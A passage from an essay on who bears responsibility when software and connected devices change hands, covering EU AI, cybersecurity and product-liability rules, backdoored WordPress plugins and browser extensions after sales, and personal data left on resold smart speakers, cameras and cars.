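Schnurr's hospital case is harder because no single company makes a change large enough to count. The hospital has bought four high-risk systems from different vendors, and each has passed its own assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it advises on anaesthetic doses during the operation. System C monitors the patient on the ward afterwards, raising alarms sooner for patients A rated high-risk and later for the others, so staff don't get too many alerts. System D uses C's predictions to help allocate beds and decide on discharges.

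A's vendor then retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were designed for the old scores. Suppose the old version rated an 80-year-old patient high-risk and the new version correctly rates her medium-risk. C's designers chose its alarm thresholds using the old ratings, so C now waits longer before alerting a nurse. D receives a lower probability of deterioration and may recommend giving her intensive-care bed to someone else.

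All four vendors can truthfully say they followed the rules. A's vendor made a planned improvement, and the others did nothing. The hospital hasn't rebranded or modified any system, so Article 25 doesn't make it a provider either. Schnurr concludes that it is not obvious where to locate the modification or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the operator who combined their systems.

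As a deployer, the hospital must monitor each system according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that using a system may create a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend the system. But the staff may notice the problem only after patients have suffered, and suspending C would leave the ward without early warnings.

Schnurr suggests that written agreements between providers and their suppliers could divide responsibility. These may not help here, because the hospital's own information system passes A's scores to C, and the two vendors might have no contract with each other. The hospital has a contract with all four vendors, so it could require each one to announce any change in the meaning of its outputs. It could then run the records of past patients through the whole chain before accepting an update. Someone at the hospital would need the skill and authority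 to reject an update that fails this test, even if it improves A.

### Products that stay connected to their makers

The household robot from the inventory probably falls outside Article 25, because tidying floors and carrying laundry aren't on the list of sensitive purposes, and the omnibus left AI in machinery mostly to the Machinery Regulation. Two other EU laws matter more to the robot's maker.

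The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to other devices or networks. The maker must assess cybersecurity risks, check outside components with due care and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The support period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The robot's maker therefore can't dismiss a flaw in the navigation package as the volunteer's problem. Cloud functions count as part of the product if the product needs them to work and the maker designed them or had them designed. Makers also have duties when they cease operations.

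These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does, as a change after sale that affects compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. According to Schnurr, the Commission's draft guidance asks whether an update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by making a new kind of attack possible. An update that only closes a security hole in the robot would normally not count as substantial. One that lets households view its camera feed remotely might, unless the maker had already assessed that feature.

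Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market takes on a maker's duties. Those duties cover only the part that the modification affects, unless the modification affects the security of the whole product. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the Act until someone substantially modifies them, but their makers still have to report exploited vulnerabilities.

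The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets the rules on who compensates people for harm. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Because liability is strict, the injured person only has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from one of the following and is within the maker's control:

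- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a connected digital service
- a substantial modification

Control includes things that the maker does or authorises, and also the mere ability to supply updates.

Suppose a company sells a robot in 2027, and an update in 2030 makes the robot misjudge stairs and fall on someone. The company can't defend itself by proving that the robot was safe in 2027. If the defect came from a self-updating speech module that the company chose to include, the injured person could claim from the company, the module's two-person supplier or both. If the company paid, it would have to recover what it could from the supplier. This is fairer to the injured person, who doesn't need to know how the robot's builders divided the work.

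| | AI Act, Article 25 | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take the maker's place | Anyone who rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available | Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and makes it available |
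| What the original maker still owes | Help for the new provider, unless it ruled out high-risk uses | Security support for the product it sold | Compensation for defects within its control |
| When it applies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### Should responsibility follow control?

The Product Liability Directive comes closest of the three to a general principle, that responsibility should follow control. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

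1. People make someone responsible for a system so that this person will prevent harm, and repair the system if prevention fails.
2. Only someone who can change, command or stop the system can do those things.
3. People take more care with that power when they have to answer for the results.
4. Whoever controls part of a system should therefore answer for how that part behaves, for as long as the control lasts.

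The opening premise leaves out compensation. A company with complete control over the robot may be bankrupt, but an insurer can pay the victim without controlling the robot. So even if the argument is right about prevention and repair, the victim may need someone other than the company in control to pay.

A hospital that can't alter a sepsis model can still test it, negotiate over it or refuse to buy it, so the claim that only a controller can prevent harm is also a little too strong. Control comes in degrees, which is a reason to divide responsibility among several parties. With the four chained systems, the hospital decided to connect them and can disconnect them, so it should answer for the combination. Each vendor should answer for its own system and for warning the hospital before the meaning of that system's outputs changes. This division is clearer than anything in Article 25, although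 a small hospital may lack the expertise to do its part.

The premise about taking care assumes that the controller can be found, has something to lose and knows about the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, cites work arguing that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control. The accountability horizon often separates the two in AI supply chains. A rule that assigns responsibility to controllers therefore also has to get them the information they need, though this doesn't refute the argument for making them responsible.

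Contracts of the kind Nissenbaum criticised are a problem because they let a company keep control of a product while disclaiming liability for it. A private agreement shouldn't decide what the company owes to people who never signed it, or who had no real choice about signing. The Product Liability Directive reflects this view, and bars makers from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

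The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. It would not help the sepsis company that lost its customers because of someone else's update. Businesses still have to rely mainly on their contracts, and those with less bargaining power will often get bad terms.

A more serious problem is that some users can't see upstream risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that current rules can leave a regulated firm liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. But ignorance is rarely a complete excuse. The paper describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model.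 The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

It seems right to hold users responsible for deciding to use a system and for what they can observe while using it. The AI Act's duties for deployers mostly fit this view. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and must monitor it and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. When a victim can't see inside a product, the Product Liability Directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely.

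Users may still decide it is safer not to monitor their systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that careful monitoring produces the evidence regulators need to penalise a firm, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly say it didn't know. A legal duty to monitor helps because failing to monitor then becomes a breach in itself. But a firm can satisfy the duty with a dashboard that nobody reads, so regulators would have to check what the firm does with the results.

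Small modifiers may be unable to meet a maker's duties. If three people adapt a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants for local businesses, they become the provider of a high-risk system, with the same basic duties as a large software company. A defender of the argument can reply that applicants need as much protection from a small company as from a large one. The law can also lighten the duties. The AI Act lets small firms use simplified documentation, and the Cyber Resilience Act can limit a modifier's duties to the part it changed. Under the Product Liability Directive, a modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect.

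These replies are weakest where the small firm depends on the original provider for information. The chatbot company can avoid the duty to help a new provider by clearly specifying that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The three people would then have all of a provider's duties and perhaps none of the documents. Schnurr notes that the separate requirement for written agreements with suppliers has no such exception, so it is unclear whether the chatbot company would still owe them something. Unless that requirement applies, the small firm should probably not build the product. If it does, applicants will depend on a firm that can't properly assess its own system and couldn't pay much compensation.

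A maker can also respond to the principle by giving up control. Since the Product Liability Directive counts the ability to send updates as control, a maker may shut down its update channel in the hope of avoiding liability for defects that arise later. The Cyber Resilience Act makes this harder during the support period, when the maker must keep handling vulnerabilities. Once that period ends, a cautious maker has a legal reason to shut the channel down, even if this leaves customers with products that nobody can repair.

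## Handing over or abandoning a software project

Suppose the volunteer who maintains the robot's navigation package no longer has time for it. The volunteer could give the project to someone who offers to help, sell it, or stop maintaining it. Any of these can let a stranger send code to every product that uses the package, because software directories attach the right to publish to a name, and a name can be transferred or abandoned.

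### What comes with the name

The big software directories include npm for JavaScript packages, WordPress.org for plugins (add-ons for WordPress websites) and the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions. Installed plugins and extensions regularly check for a newer version under the same name, and many install it automatically. The directory checks that the publishing account has permission to release new versions, but not that the person users decided to trust still controls the account.

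Permissions also carry over to a new owner. If a user has let a browser extension read every page they visit, it keeps that access after it changes hands. Reviews, download counts and badges stay on the project's page. *Take Over an Existing Plugin*, in WordPress.org's developer handbook, tells new owners that they keep the old reviews and "inherit the good and the bad."

A maintainer can give away control of a package that many others depend on. In 2018 Dominic Tarr still maintained event-stream, a JavaScript package that developers downloaded about two million times a week, although he had stopped using it years earlier. A stranger offered to take over and Tarr agreed. The new maintainer added a component that turned out to contain code for stealing from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. Tarr earned nothing from the package and had little reason to investigate a volunteer. Nobody consulted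 Copay's developers, who had a great deal to lose.

An offer to take over a project is harder to refuse when it comes with money. Wordfence's *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* (2018) notes that most plugins are free and that authors who earn nothing from them often lose interest. In 2017, the security company found that almost half of the plugins on WordPress.org had not been updated in more than two years, so a dishonest buyer had many owners to approach who had lost interest.

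### The sale of Essential Plugin

In April 2026, a client of Austin Ginder, who maintains WordPress sites professionally, reported a security warning about a plugin called Countdown Timer Ultimate. Ginder used backups and the plugin's public history to work out what had happened, and published his findings on anchor.host in *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*.

A team in India began building plugins in about 2015 and published more than 30 under the name Essential Plugin. By late 2024 its revenue had fallen by 35–45%. One of the founders listed the whole business on Flippa, a marketplace for online companies, and a buyer paid a six-figure sum for it in early 2025. Ginder could identify the buyer only as "Kris", who had a background in search-engine optimisation, cryptocurrency and marketing for online gambling. Flippa published a case study about the sale that July.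 PC Gamer's *Someone has apparently snaffled up 31 WordPress plugins* notes that the backdoor followed barely a month later.

The new owner's WordPress.org account was created on 12 May 2025, and the last changes from the sellers' account date from that week. The first code from the new account was released on 8 August. The release notes mentioned only a compatibility check with the latest version of WordPress, but the release added 191 lines, including a backdoor that let the owner's server run code on any site with the plugin. The buyer hid the backdoor in an existing module that had collected usage statistics for years.

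The backdoor lay unused for eight months, until the server began sending out malicious code on 5 and 6 April 2026. On the site Ginder examined, the code nearly tripled the size of an important configuration file. The code also added spam links and fake pages that only Google's search crawler could see, so the site's owner would have noticed nothing unusual.

WordPress.org closed 31 of the buyer's plugins on 7 April. The next day it forced the sites that used them to install an update that stopped the plugins from contacting the buyer's server. But the update didn't touch the configuration file, so sites that were already infected kept serving spam. In a notice that a user copied into the support thread *Warning from WordPress.org Plugins Team*, WordPress.org warned site owners that the update might have missed something and strongly advised them to inspect their sites.

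The number of victims is uncertain. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) gives a total of 400,000 installations across all the plugins, but other reports put the number of active sites at about 20,000.

The buyer had just spent six figures and could obviously afford to compensate victims, but that didn't help them if nobody could find the buyer. In late August the registration of Essential Plugin's domain changed to a different name, with a Zurich address and an encrypted email account. The buyer's line of work also suggested a way to profit from neglecting users, since hidden links help gambling sites rise in search results. Ginder says on anchor.host that both the listing and this background were public. A seller who asked how the buyer would recoup the price of free plugins with falling revenue might have become suspicious.

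Attackers can gain access to websites quite cheaply by buying a plugin that the sites already use. In 2017 someone paid $15,000 for Display Widgets, a plugin with 200,000 installations (7.5 cents each), and used it to spread advertisements for payday loans. According to Ginder, the same buyer compromised at least nine plugins.

### What WordPress.org checked and whom it told

Site owners could find out that Essential Plugin had a new owner only by looking, and people had been asking WordPress.org for years to change this. In 2017 the developer blobfolio proposed, in *WP-Admin Notice*, warning site owners whenever a plugin's list of contributors changed. The developer later closed the request. The directory's team was already working on a broader auditing system, and most users seemed unlikely to read or understand such a warning. The feature ended up in a separate plugin for people with a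 special interest in security.

Another developer, ianatkins, tried again in 2020 with *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*. Members, a lightweight plugin for managing what users may do on a site, had changed owners and started to promote paid add-ons. None of this was malicious, but ianatkins had taken a while to work out why a reliable plugin had changed direction. The request proposed a dashboard notice with the new owner's first release, a note on the plugin's page and fresh consent for any data sharing. It was still open in April 2026.

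A member of the WordPress.org plugin team favoured notifying users when a plugin changes owner, but she expected to catch "MAYBE half of the changes". The directory cannot detect a sale if someone sells a whole company, including its WordPress.org account. WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?* responded that catching half of the changes would be better than catching none.

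The Essential Plugin case supports WP Tavern's argument. WordPress.org already kept an internal record of new publishers, and the plugin's new owner used a new account, so WordPress.org could have alerted site owners almost three months before the backdoor. However, a buyer who knew about the notices could avoid them by asking for the seller's password as part of the deal. WordPress.org could partly prevent this by closing any plugin whose owner sells the account secretly. Honest sellers would then have a reason to report sales, and failing to report one would be a warning sign.

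The WordPress plugin directory's transfer rules focus on whether the old owner agreed. *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* says that owners of plugins with fewer than 10,000 users can transfer them with a button. Owners of larger plugins must email the team with a brief explanation and the new owner's username. The team may refuse if the plugin is critical to WordPress or the request doesn't seem to come from the real owner, but most requests go through. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it does little against a dishonest buyer, because the seller really has consented.

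Adopting an abandoned plugin through the team is much harder. Under the adoption rules, the team reviews the whole plugin as if it were new, judges whether the applicant can maintain it, and gives the original developer 30 days to object. It also closes the plugin while it adds the new owner. A stranger who buys a thriving plugin from its owner gets almost no scrutiny. This difference is hard to justify from the users' point of view, since the thriving plugin probably reaches more of them.

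WordPress.org applies its strictest transfer rules only to plugins it features or labels as beta. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* observed that most of these already belonged to the WordPress project or to Automattic, a company closely tied to it, and that the other 59,000 or more plugins got no extra protection. In March 2026, three weeks before the backdoor became active, *Changeset 14718* (2026) relaxed these rules. Owners of featured plugins can again decide who may publish, although the plugin team gets an email when an owner adds someone. A full transfer still needs the team's approval.

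### Changes since April 2026

WordPress.org has responded mainly by checking the code rather than the owner. Until June 2026, it distributed each release as soon as the developer published it. *Protect The Shire* (2026), which gives the Essential Plugin sale as one of its reasons, introduced a delay of up to 24 hours for people and software to look for problems. The delay is now six hours.

In September, Perez (2026) announced in *Automated security review for plugin releases* that several AI models and a malware scanner would examine every release during the delay. If they give a release a high risk score, WordPress.org blocks it automatically and sites stay on the previous version. Perez writes that in July someone added a backdoor to a plugin with about 20,000 installations. The automated review spotted the backdoor, and the team closed the plugin 26 minutes after Wordfence reported it,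 before the update system had delivered the release to any site. Dobler (2026) reported in *WordPress.org stoppt Hintertüren in sechs Plugins vor der Auslieferung* that in November WordPress.org stopped backdoors in six plugins that an intruder had published through a stolen account.

This review would have had a good chance of catching Essential Plugin's first release, because the backdoor was in the code. The delay alone would not have stopped a buyer who was willing to wait eight months. Buyers can also adapt by keeping the malicious part out of the release. *WordPress Plugins Compromised Without a Single File Change* (Mascellino, August 2026) describes attackers who put backdoors on WordPress sites by tampering with a data feed that the plugins read. No plugin file changed, so a review of new releases would have missed the attack.

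Neither announcement offers site owners a notice when a plugin changes hands, and both give WordPress.org more power over plugins. In 2024, during a dispute with the hosting company WP Engine, WordPress.org used its control of updates to switch sites from WP Engine's free plugin Advanced Custom Fields to a different one as part of a routine update. Robertson (2026), in *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?*, asks who can review such a decision. Robertson works for a competitor of WP Engine and helps run an alternative system for distributing plugins, but the question is still a good one. WP Engine could go to court to get its access back, which is not a realistic option for the owner of a small website.

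### QuickLens and the browser stores

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs, had more than two million users when its developer sold it to an unnamed buyer in June 2020. Users later found code in the Chrome Web Store version that was missing from the project's public source code, and Google removed the extension as malware in February 2021.

The QuickLens extension, which let people search parts of their screen with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users. Its developer listed it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The owner's name on the store page changed on 1 February 2026, and the malicious update came on 17 February. QuickLens still worked as before, but it also removed some of the protections websites use against injected code and checked an outside server for new instructions every five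 minutes. The harmful code never appeared in the extension's own files.

ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users from the same developer, also changed owners that month and turned malicious. Both extensions carried the store's Featured badge. The badge may have been deserved when Google awarded it, but it remained under an owner Google had not assessed. None of this shows that the original developer knew what the buyer intended.

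The browser extension Under New Management watches for changes to the developer's details on a user's other extensions, which can be a sign that an extension has changed hands. Chipp.in recommended it in 2024 because no browser announced such changes itself. Giving another extension access to the browser is an odd way to solve this problem, but it may help an administrator who looks after many computers.

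Transfers are slower in Microsoft's Edge store, where they typically take about three weeks, according to Microsoft. The public page shows the previous owner's name until the new owner publishes an update, so users cannot learn of the sale from the page before the new owner's first code is released.

Google tightened its data rules in 2026 and began asking developers to tell users when an extension's data practices change after installation, Android Authority reports. This should help when an honest company buys an extension and wants to earn money from advertising, but QuickLens's buyer would presumably have ignored the rule.

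### Old names that still receive traffic

If a maintainer leaves without handing a project over, strangers may be able to take its name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had this problem. A model's address there consists of an account name and a model name, and many programs fetch models by that address alone. After a user deleted an account, Hugging Face let someone else register its name. The new holder could then publish a different model at the old address, and programs that still used that address would fetch the new model.

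A proper transfer could leave the same gap. When a model moves to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Nothing breaks, so users have no reason to update the address in their programs. If the original owner later deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and publish a model at the old address, and that model takes priority over the redirect. The new owner may then lose some users to the stranger despite having done everything right.

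Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry inherited the weakness. Both offered catalogues of Hugging Face models that customers could launch in a few clicks, and some entries pointed to accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered the names of such accounts and showed that its own code would run in the environment meant for the customer's model. Customers had good reason to think Google or Microsoft had checked the catalogue.

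After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models with missing authors and blocked customers from launching them. This protects people who use Google's catalogue, but not companies whose own programs fetch a model by name. Unit 42 advised these companies to specify an exact version of the model or keep a copy in storage they control.

Domain names cause similar trouble, and they are easier to sell. Polyfill.io supplied small pieces of code that helped older browsers display modern websites. Visitors' browsers fetched the code directly from polyfill.io instead of from a copy installed on each site, so whoever held the domain could change the code at any time. In February 2024 the company Funnull bought the domain. Andrew Betts, who had created the project but didn't control the domain, urged every site to remove the code immediately. In June the security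 company Sansec reported that polyfill.io was sending some mobile visitors to betting sites, and that more than 100,000 websites still used it.

Betts's warning was early, public and correct, but four months later a huge number of sites had not acted on it. Companies that had their own control over the pages or the domain finally protected many of these sites. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, replaced the polyfill.io links on its customers' pages with links to a safe copy, and the registrar suspended the domain.

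### A hand-over procedure and what it costs

A good hand-over requires work from the seller, the platform and the users. Demanding all of it for a plugin with forty users would be wasteful, so a platform should apply the most laborious steps only to projects with many users or unusually broad permissions.

1. The seller and the platform vet the buyer. The seller should find out the buyer's legal name, look at the buyer's other projects and ask how the purchase will pay for itself. This takes time and may lose the sale, because a careless buyer may well offer more. For the platform the main cost is staff. *Update on the status of the team* (2026) reports that three new WordPress.org reviewers needed about two months of onboarding and mentoring. Identity checks would also exclude some competent people who want to stay anonymous, as TrueCrypt's developers did, and a criminal can pay someone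 respectable to act as the buyer.

2. The platform tells users about the sale before control changes. The notice should give the old and new owners and the date, and appear on the project's page and wherever users install updates. Building it should be fairly cheap, but most sales are harmless, so people would soon learn to ignore the notices. The platform should therefore also publish every transfer in a list that software can read. One security company that investigated the buyers on the list could warn thousands of people who never read a notice.

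3. The buyer waits, perhaps for 30 days, before getting the right to publish. During that time the old owner still handles urgent fixes. This costs the seller another month of work on a project they want to leave, and the buyer's money may have to sit with a third party. It is also useless unless somebody spends the month looking into the buyer. Essential Plugin's new account waited almost three months before publishing anything, and nobody looked.

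4. Users agree to the new owner, and stay on the old owner's last version until they do. Chrome already does something similar when an update needs significant new permissions, by disabling the extension until the user accepts them. The cost is that many people will never respond, and will miss security fixes as a result. The platform could let urgent fixes through without consent, but it would have to confirm for itself that a release really was a fix. Essential Plugin's release notes show why it can't rely on the owner's description.

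5. The platform reviews the new owner's first release before anyone receives it. The review should compare it with the old owner's last version, and include any newly added components and any outside servers that the software contacts. Automated review makes this much cheaper than it used to be, but it will sometimes block honest developers, and Perez warns that publishing a corrected release is almost always faster than waiting for an appeal. A patient buyer can make the first release harmless, so the closer scrutiny should continue for perhaps a year.

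6. The seller and the platform retire whatever the buyer doesn't need. WordPress.org's transfer button leaves the old owner's publishing rights in place, as dd32 noted in *Add "Transfer this plugin" to the new Danger Zone*, so someone has to remove them. The platform should never give an old account or project name to a new user. The seller should keep paying for any domain that installed copies still contact, unless it goes to the buyer. A domain costs only a few dollars a year, but someone has to remember it for as long as the old copies survive. Permanently reserving names also uses up good ones, and can annoy a newcomer with a legitimate claim to one.

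7. Users who can manage it keep a fixed version. For the robot's maker, this means the checked copy of the navigation package from its inventory, and the cost is having to watch for security fixes. An ordinary household can't reasonably do this. It wouldn't have worked well for polyfill.io's customers either, because the service sent different code to different browsers, although they could have hosted a copy of the whole service themselves.

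The waiting period in this procedure differs from WordPress.org's delay, which applies to every release from every owner. Rafaela (2026), in *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*, found that over 17 days in July the WordPress.org delay held back 81 releases that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities. The affected plugins had about 9.9 million installations in total, and nine of the fixes were for flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10.

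Rafaela's employer, Patchstack, sells protection against unpatched flaws, so it benefits if people worry about the delay. Rafaela also looked for attacks on these flaws during the delays and found none. Still, attackers sometimes attack within hours of a fix becoming public, so Rafaela's proposal to review confirmed security fixes faster seems reasonable. Making the buyer wait for publishing rights avoids most of the problem, because the old owner can keep releasing fixes in the meantime.

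### Would obstacles leave more projects abandoned?

The strictest version of this procedure might discourage people from handing projects over at all. A volunteer who gets nothing from a package is unlikely to spend a month helping a platform investigate a successor, and may stop replying to emails. Users would then have software that nobody repairs. WordPress.org shares this concern, and its handbook encourages developers to offer neglected plugins for adoption "instead of letting those plugins stagnate". Some owners would also avoid the process by quietly giving the buyer their password, which would leave the platform knowing less than it does today.

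The danger of abandoning a project depends on what the software does. A countdown timer that nobody has touched for three years may still work well, and users can see the date of its last update and replace it when they like. If a malicious buyer takes it over, it will look healthier because it has a new release and an active owner. The users of event-stream would have been better off if Tarr had archived it. Abandonment is much more dangerous for software such as an encryption library, because researchers are likely to find flaws that someone has to fix quickly. For a project like that, a platform should accept more risk to find a new maintainer and put more of its own staff time into checking candidates.

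Nobody seems to have measured how many maintainers would give up if transfers became harder. Until someone does, it makes sense for platforms to do most of the extra work and ask little of unpaid volunteers. Platforms could also make it easy to close a project properly, because a maintainer who wants to leave today may see no choice except to hand the project to whoever asks or disappear. One button could mark the project as finished, stop new installations, reserve the name permanently and suggest alternatives.

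The best successor may be a company that already depends on the project. Suppose a volunteer maintains a navigation package that a company uses in its robots. The company has a strong reason to keep the package safe, and its customers know how to contact it. If it takes over, it might neglect features that other users need, and it would have to pay an engineer to do work it has been getting for free. But offering the project to the company would also let it know that the volunteer is leaving before someone else takes over.

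## Reselling a connected device

When a household sells its robot, the maker keeps the signing key and the update channel. The sale should transfer a smaller set of powers, such as starting the robot, looking through its camera and deciding who else may do either. Handing over the machine doesn't automatically transfer any of these powers, though both parties may assume it does.

### What a reset leaves behind

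A complete hand-over has to deal with five things, which are stored in different places:

- The device's own settings, including the seller's Wi-Fi password. A local factory reset should erase these.
- The maker's record of the owner, which links the device to an account on the maker's servers.
- App sessions. A phone stays signed in by keeping a token that the server accepts in place of a password.
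- Shared users and linked services, such as a relative's account or another company's smart-home hub.
- Stored data, such as maps, contacts and recordings, on the device or in the cloud.

Giese and Noubir (2021), in *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, found that Amazon's record of a speaker's owner and the owner's data on the speaker are not always deleted together. If the owner resets the speaker through the Alexa app or Amazon's website, Amazon deletes its record and sends the speaker a command to wipe itself. Resetting with the button on the speaker deletes Amazon's record only if the speaker is online. An owner who uses the button while the speaker is offline, for example at a flea market, therefore leaves it linked to their Amazon account. If the owner unplugs the speaker before removing it from the account, it can't receive the wipe command and still holds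 their Wi-Fi password.

The reset button was also misleading. Owners had to hold it for 25 seconds, but after 10 to 15 seconds the light turned orange and the speaker entered Wi-Fi setup. An owner who let go at that point would think the reset had worked, as the researchers themselves did, but the speaker would reconnect with all its old data the next time it had power.

### Sellers who can still command the device

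Charles Henderson, who led a security-testing team at IBM, traded in a connected car and bought a new one from the same maker. According to Silicon UK's *IBM Researcher Warns Of Second-Hand Car Security Risk*, he took the precaution of deleting his personal information, resetting the phone book and garage door opener, and revoking the car's connections to his devices. The dealership took similar steps. But the old car stayed in his app, and he still had access to it more than two years later. Henderson (2017) wondered whether makers designed connected features only for the first owner, who brings in the revenue.

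Henderson then tested apps from four major carmakers, and all of them let previous owners in, according to WTKR's *Why buying used cars could put your safety at risk* (2017). The dashboard didn't show the buyer who had access. Even a buyer who suspected something needed the dealer's help to remove Henderson, as Digital Trends' *Used smart home devices may give previous owners access* explains.

This was nearly ten years ago, and four unnamed makers are a small sample. But New Jersey Auto Retailer's *Factory Reset Isn't Enough to Ensure Vehicle Data Privacy* (2026) still warns dealers that a previous owner's app can keep working after a reset, which could let that person track the car or open its doors. Nobody seems to have bought a sample of used cars and counted how many former owners could still unlock them.

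A linked service can let a former owner keep access to a device even when the maker's own app no longer works. In 2019 the former owner of a Nest security camera found that he could still see through it after resetting it, because he had once connected it to a Wink smart-home hub. *Bought a second-hand Nest Cam?* (Cluley, 2019) reports that Wirecutter reporters reproduced this and got a series of still images from their own reset camera. Google soon fixed the problem, but until then a buyer could have followed every instruction in the manual and the previous owner could still have seen into the house.

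### Buyers who inherit the seller's data

Giese and Noubir also bought 86 used Echo Dots between July 2019 and November 2020, from eBay sellers in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and from American flea markets. They read each memory chip with a script that looked for Wi-Fi credentials and signs of an owner, without extracting names or passwords. Their table lists 57 speakers (66%, though the paper's text gives 61%) that still had the previous owner's setup, 24 that had been reset and five that were unused. All 13 speakers sold as broken still held their data, mostly because a faulty power supply or connector had prevented a reset.

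For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether the 57 speakers could still reach their sellers' Amazon accounts, and instead used speakers they had set up themselves. They copied the Wi-Fi name and password from a speaker's memory and created a network with the same details elsewhere. The speaker connected and gave the previous owner's name when asked "Who am I?" It could place orders and control the owner's smart-home devices, and the owner got no notice that it had moved. By asking it for nearby grocery stores, the researchers could locate the owner's home to within about 150 metres.

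Even a proper reset didn't erase everything. Flash memory wears out with use, so its controller writes changed data to a fresh block and clears the old block later. Sellers tend to unplug a device soon after resetting it, before the controller has cleared the old blocks. The researchers recovered traces from speakers that other people had reset, although this took specialist work on the chip. They recommended encrypting the user's data and deleting the key during a reset, which would make any leftover copies unreadable. Amazon confirmed the findings and was still working on a fix when the paper came out.

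Later evidence on household devices is thin. Schmalbach's *A Factory Reset Left the Previous Owner's GPS Coordinates on a Kasa Camera* describes a July 2026 test of one Kasa EC71 indoor camera by the security researcher Christopher Childress. After a factory reset, the camera gave the former owner's exact coordinates to anyone who joined its setup network. Childress also found the owner's email address and a weakly protected form of the password, but only by reading the memory chip. TP-Link's *Security Advisory* (2026) confirms that the camera revealed its location without a password and lists an update that fixes this, but it doesn't discuss resets.

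The evidence on robots is older and comes from a few machines. Tom's Guide's *Giving Away a Smart Home Device?* reports on a 2019 talk by Giese. He bought an Ecovacs vacuum that its previous owner had reset, and found room maps, Wi-Fi credentials and enough network information to locate that owner's home in Magdeburg. Much of the data was still readable after he reset the vacuum three more times. Another robot vacuum, which he didn't name, encrypted its data and deleted the key properly. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what data could be recovered from a sample of resold household robots.

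Privacy4Cars' *Deleting Personal Data from Vehicles* (2024) describes an undercover audit of 46 British car dealerships between December 2023 and May 2024. Thirty-five of them said they always deleted personal data. Shoppers took 70 test drives at those 35 and found a previous driver's data in 40 of the cars (57%). Privacy4Cars gains from bad results because it sells deletion software, and the British motor auctions' association has since made it the first approved supplier under a new certification scheme, according to Geldards' *Vehicle Data Deletion*. However, the shoppers could see the data for themselves on the cars' screens.

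Data can also survive after a car is scrapped. For *Privacy Implications of Personally Identifiable Information in Discarded Vehicle Entertainment Systems*, Acharya, Papadopoulos and colleagues bought dashboard computers from scrapped cars for $20 to $100 each and recovered contacts, location histories and live credentials that might give access to vehicles still on the road. Their 2025 summary doesn't include the number of units, so it shows that such data can be recovered but not how often.

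The Privacy4Cars paper includes an opinion from the barrister Aidan Eardley on who must delete the data. A dealer that buys a car for resale becomes responsible under UK data protection law for the personal data stored in it, and can't avoid this by telling the previous driver to delete it. The dealer can therefore face both action by a regulator and a claim for compensation. The same law exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so when one person sells a camera to another on eBay, both will usually have to protect themselves.

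Researchers also know little about why so many sellers fail to erase their data. Some may forget, and others may follow instructions that don't work. Ruiz and Jois (2026) point out in *Hey, Can We Go Thrift Shopping?* that earlier studies examined either what people believed about deletion or what remained on devices, but not both. They propose to interview sellers, buy their devices, examine the memory and show the sellers what was left, but they have not reported results yet.

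### How an ownership voucher works

An ownership voucher is a digital document in which each owner signs the device over to the next. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, uses vouchers in its FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) standard. Each party signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and others check the signature with a public key that the party can give to anyone.

Suppose a maker sells a robot to a distributor, which sells it to Ana, who later sells it to Ben.

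1. In the factory, the maker gives the robot its own key and stores a fingerprint of the maker's public key inside it. The maker also creates the voucher.
2. The distributor sends the maker its public key. The maker adds an entry to the voucher that names this key as the next owner's, and signs the entry.
3. The distributor adds and signs an entry that names Ana's public key. Nobody has had to open the box.
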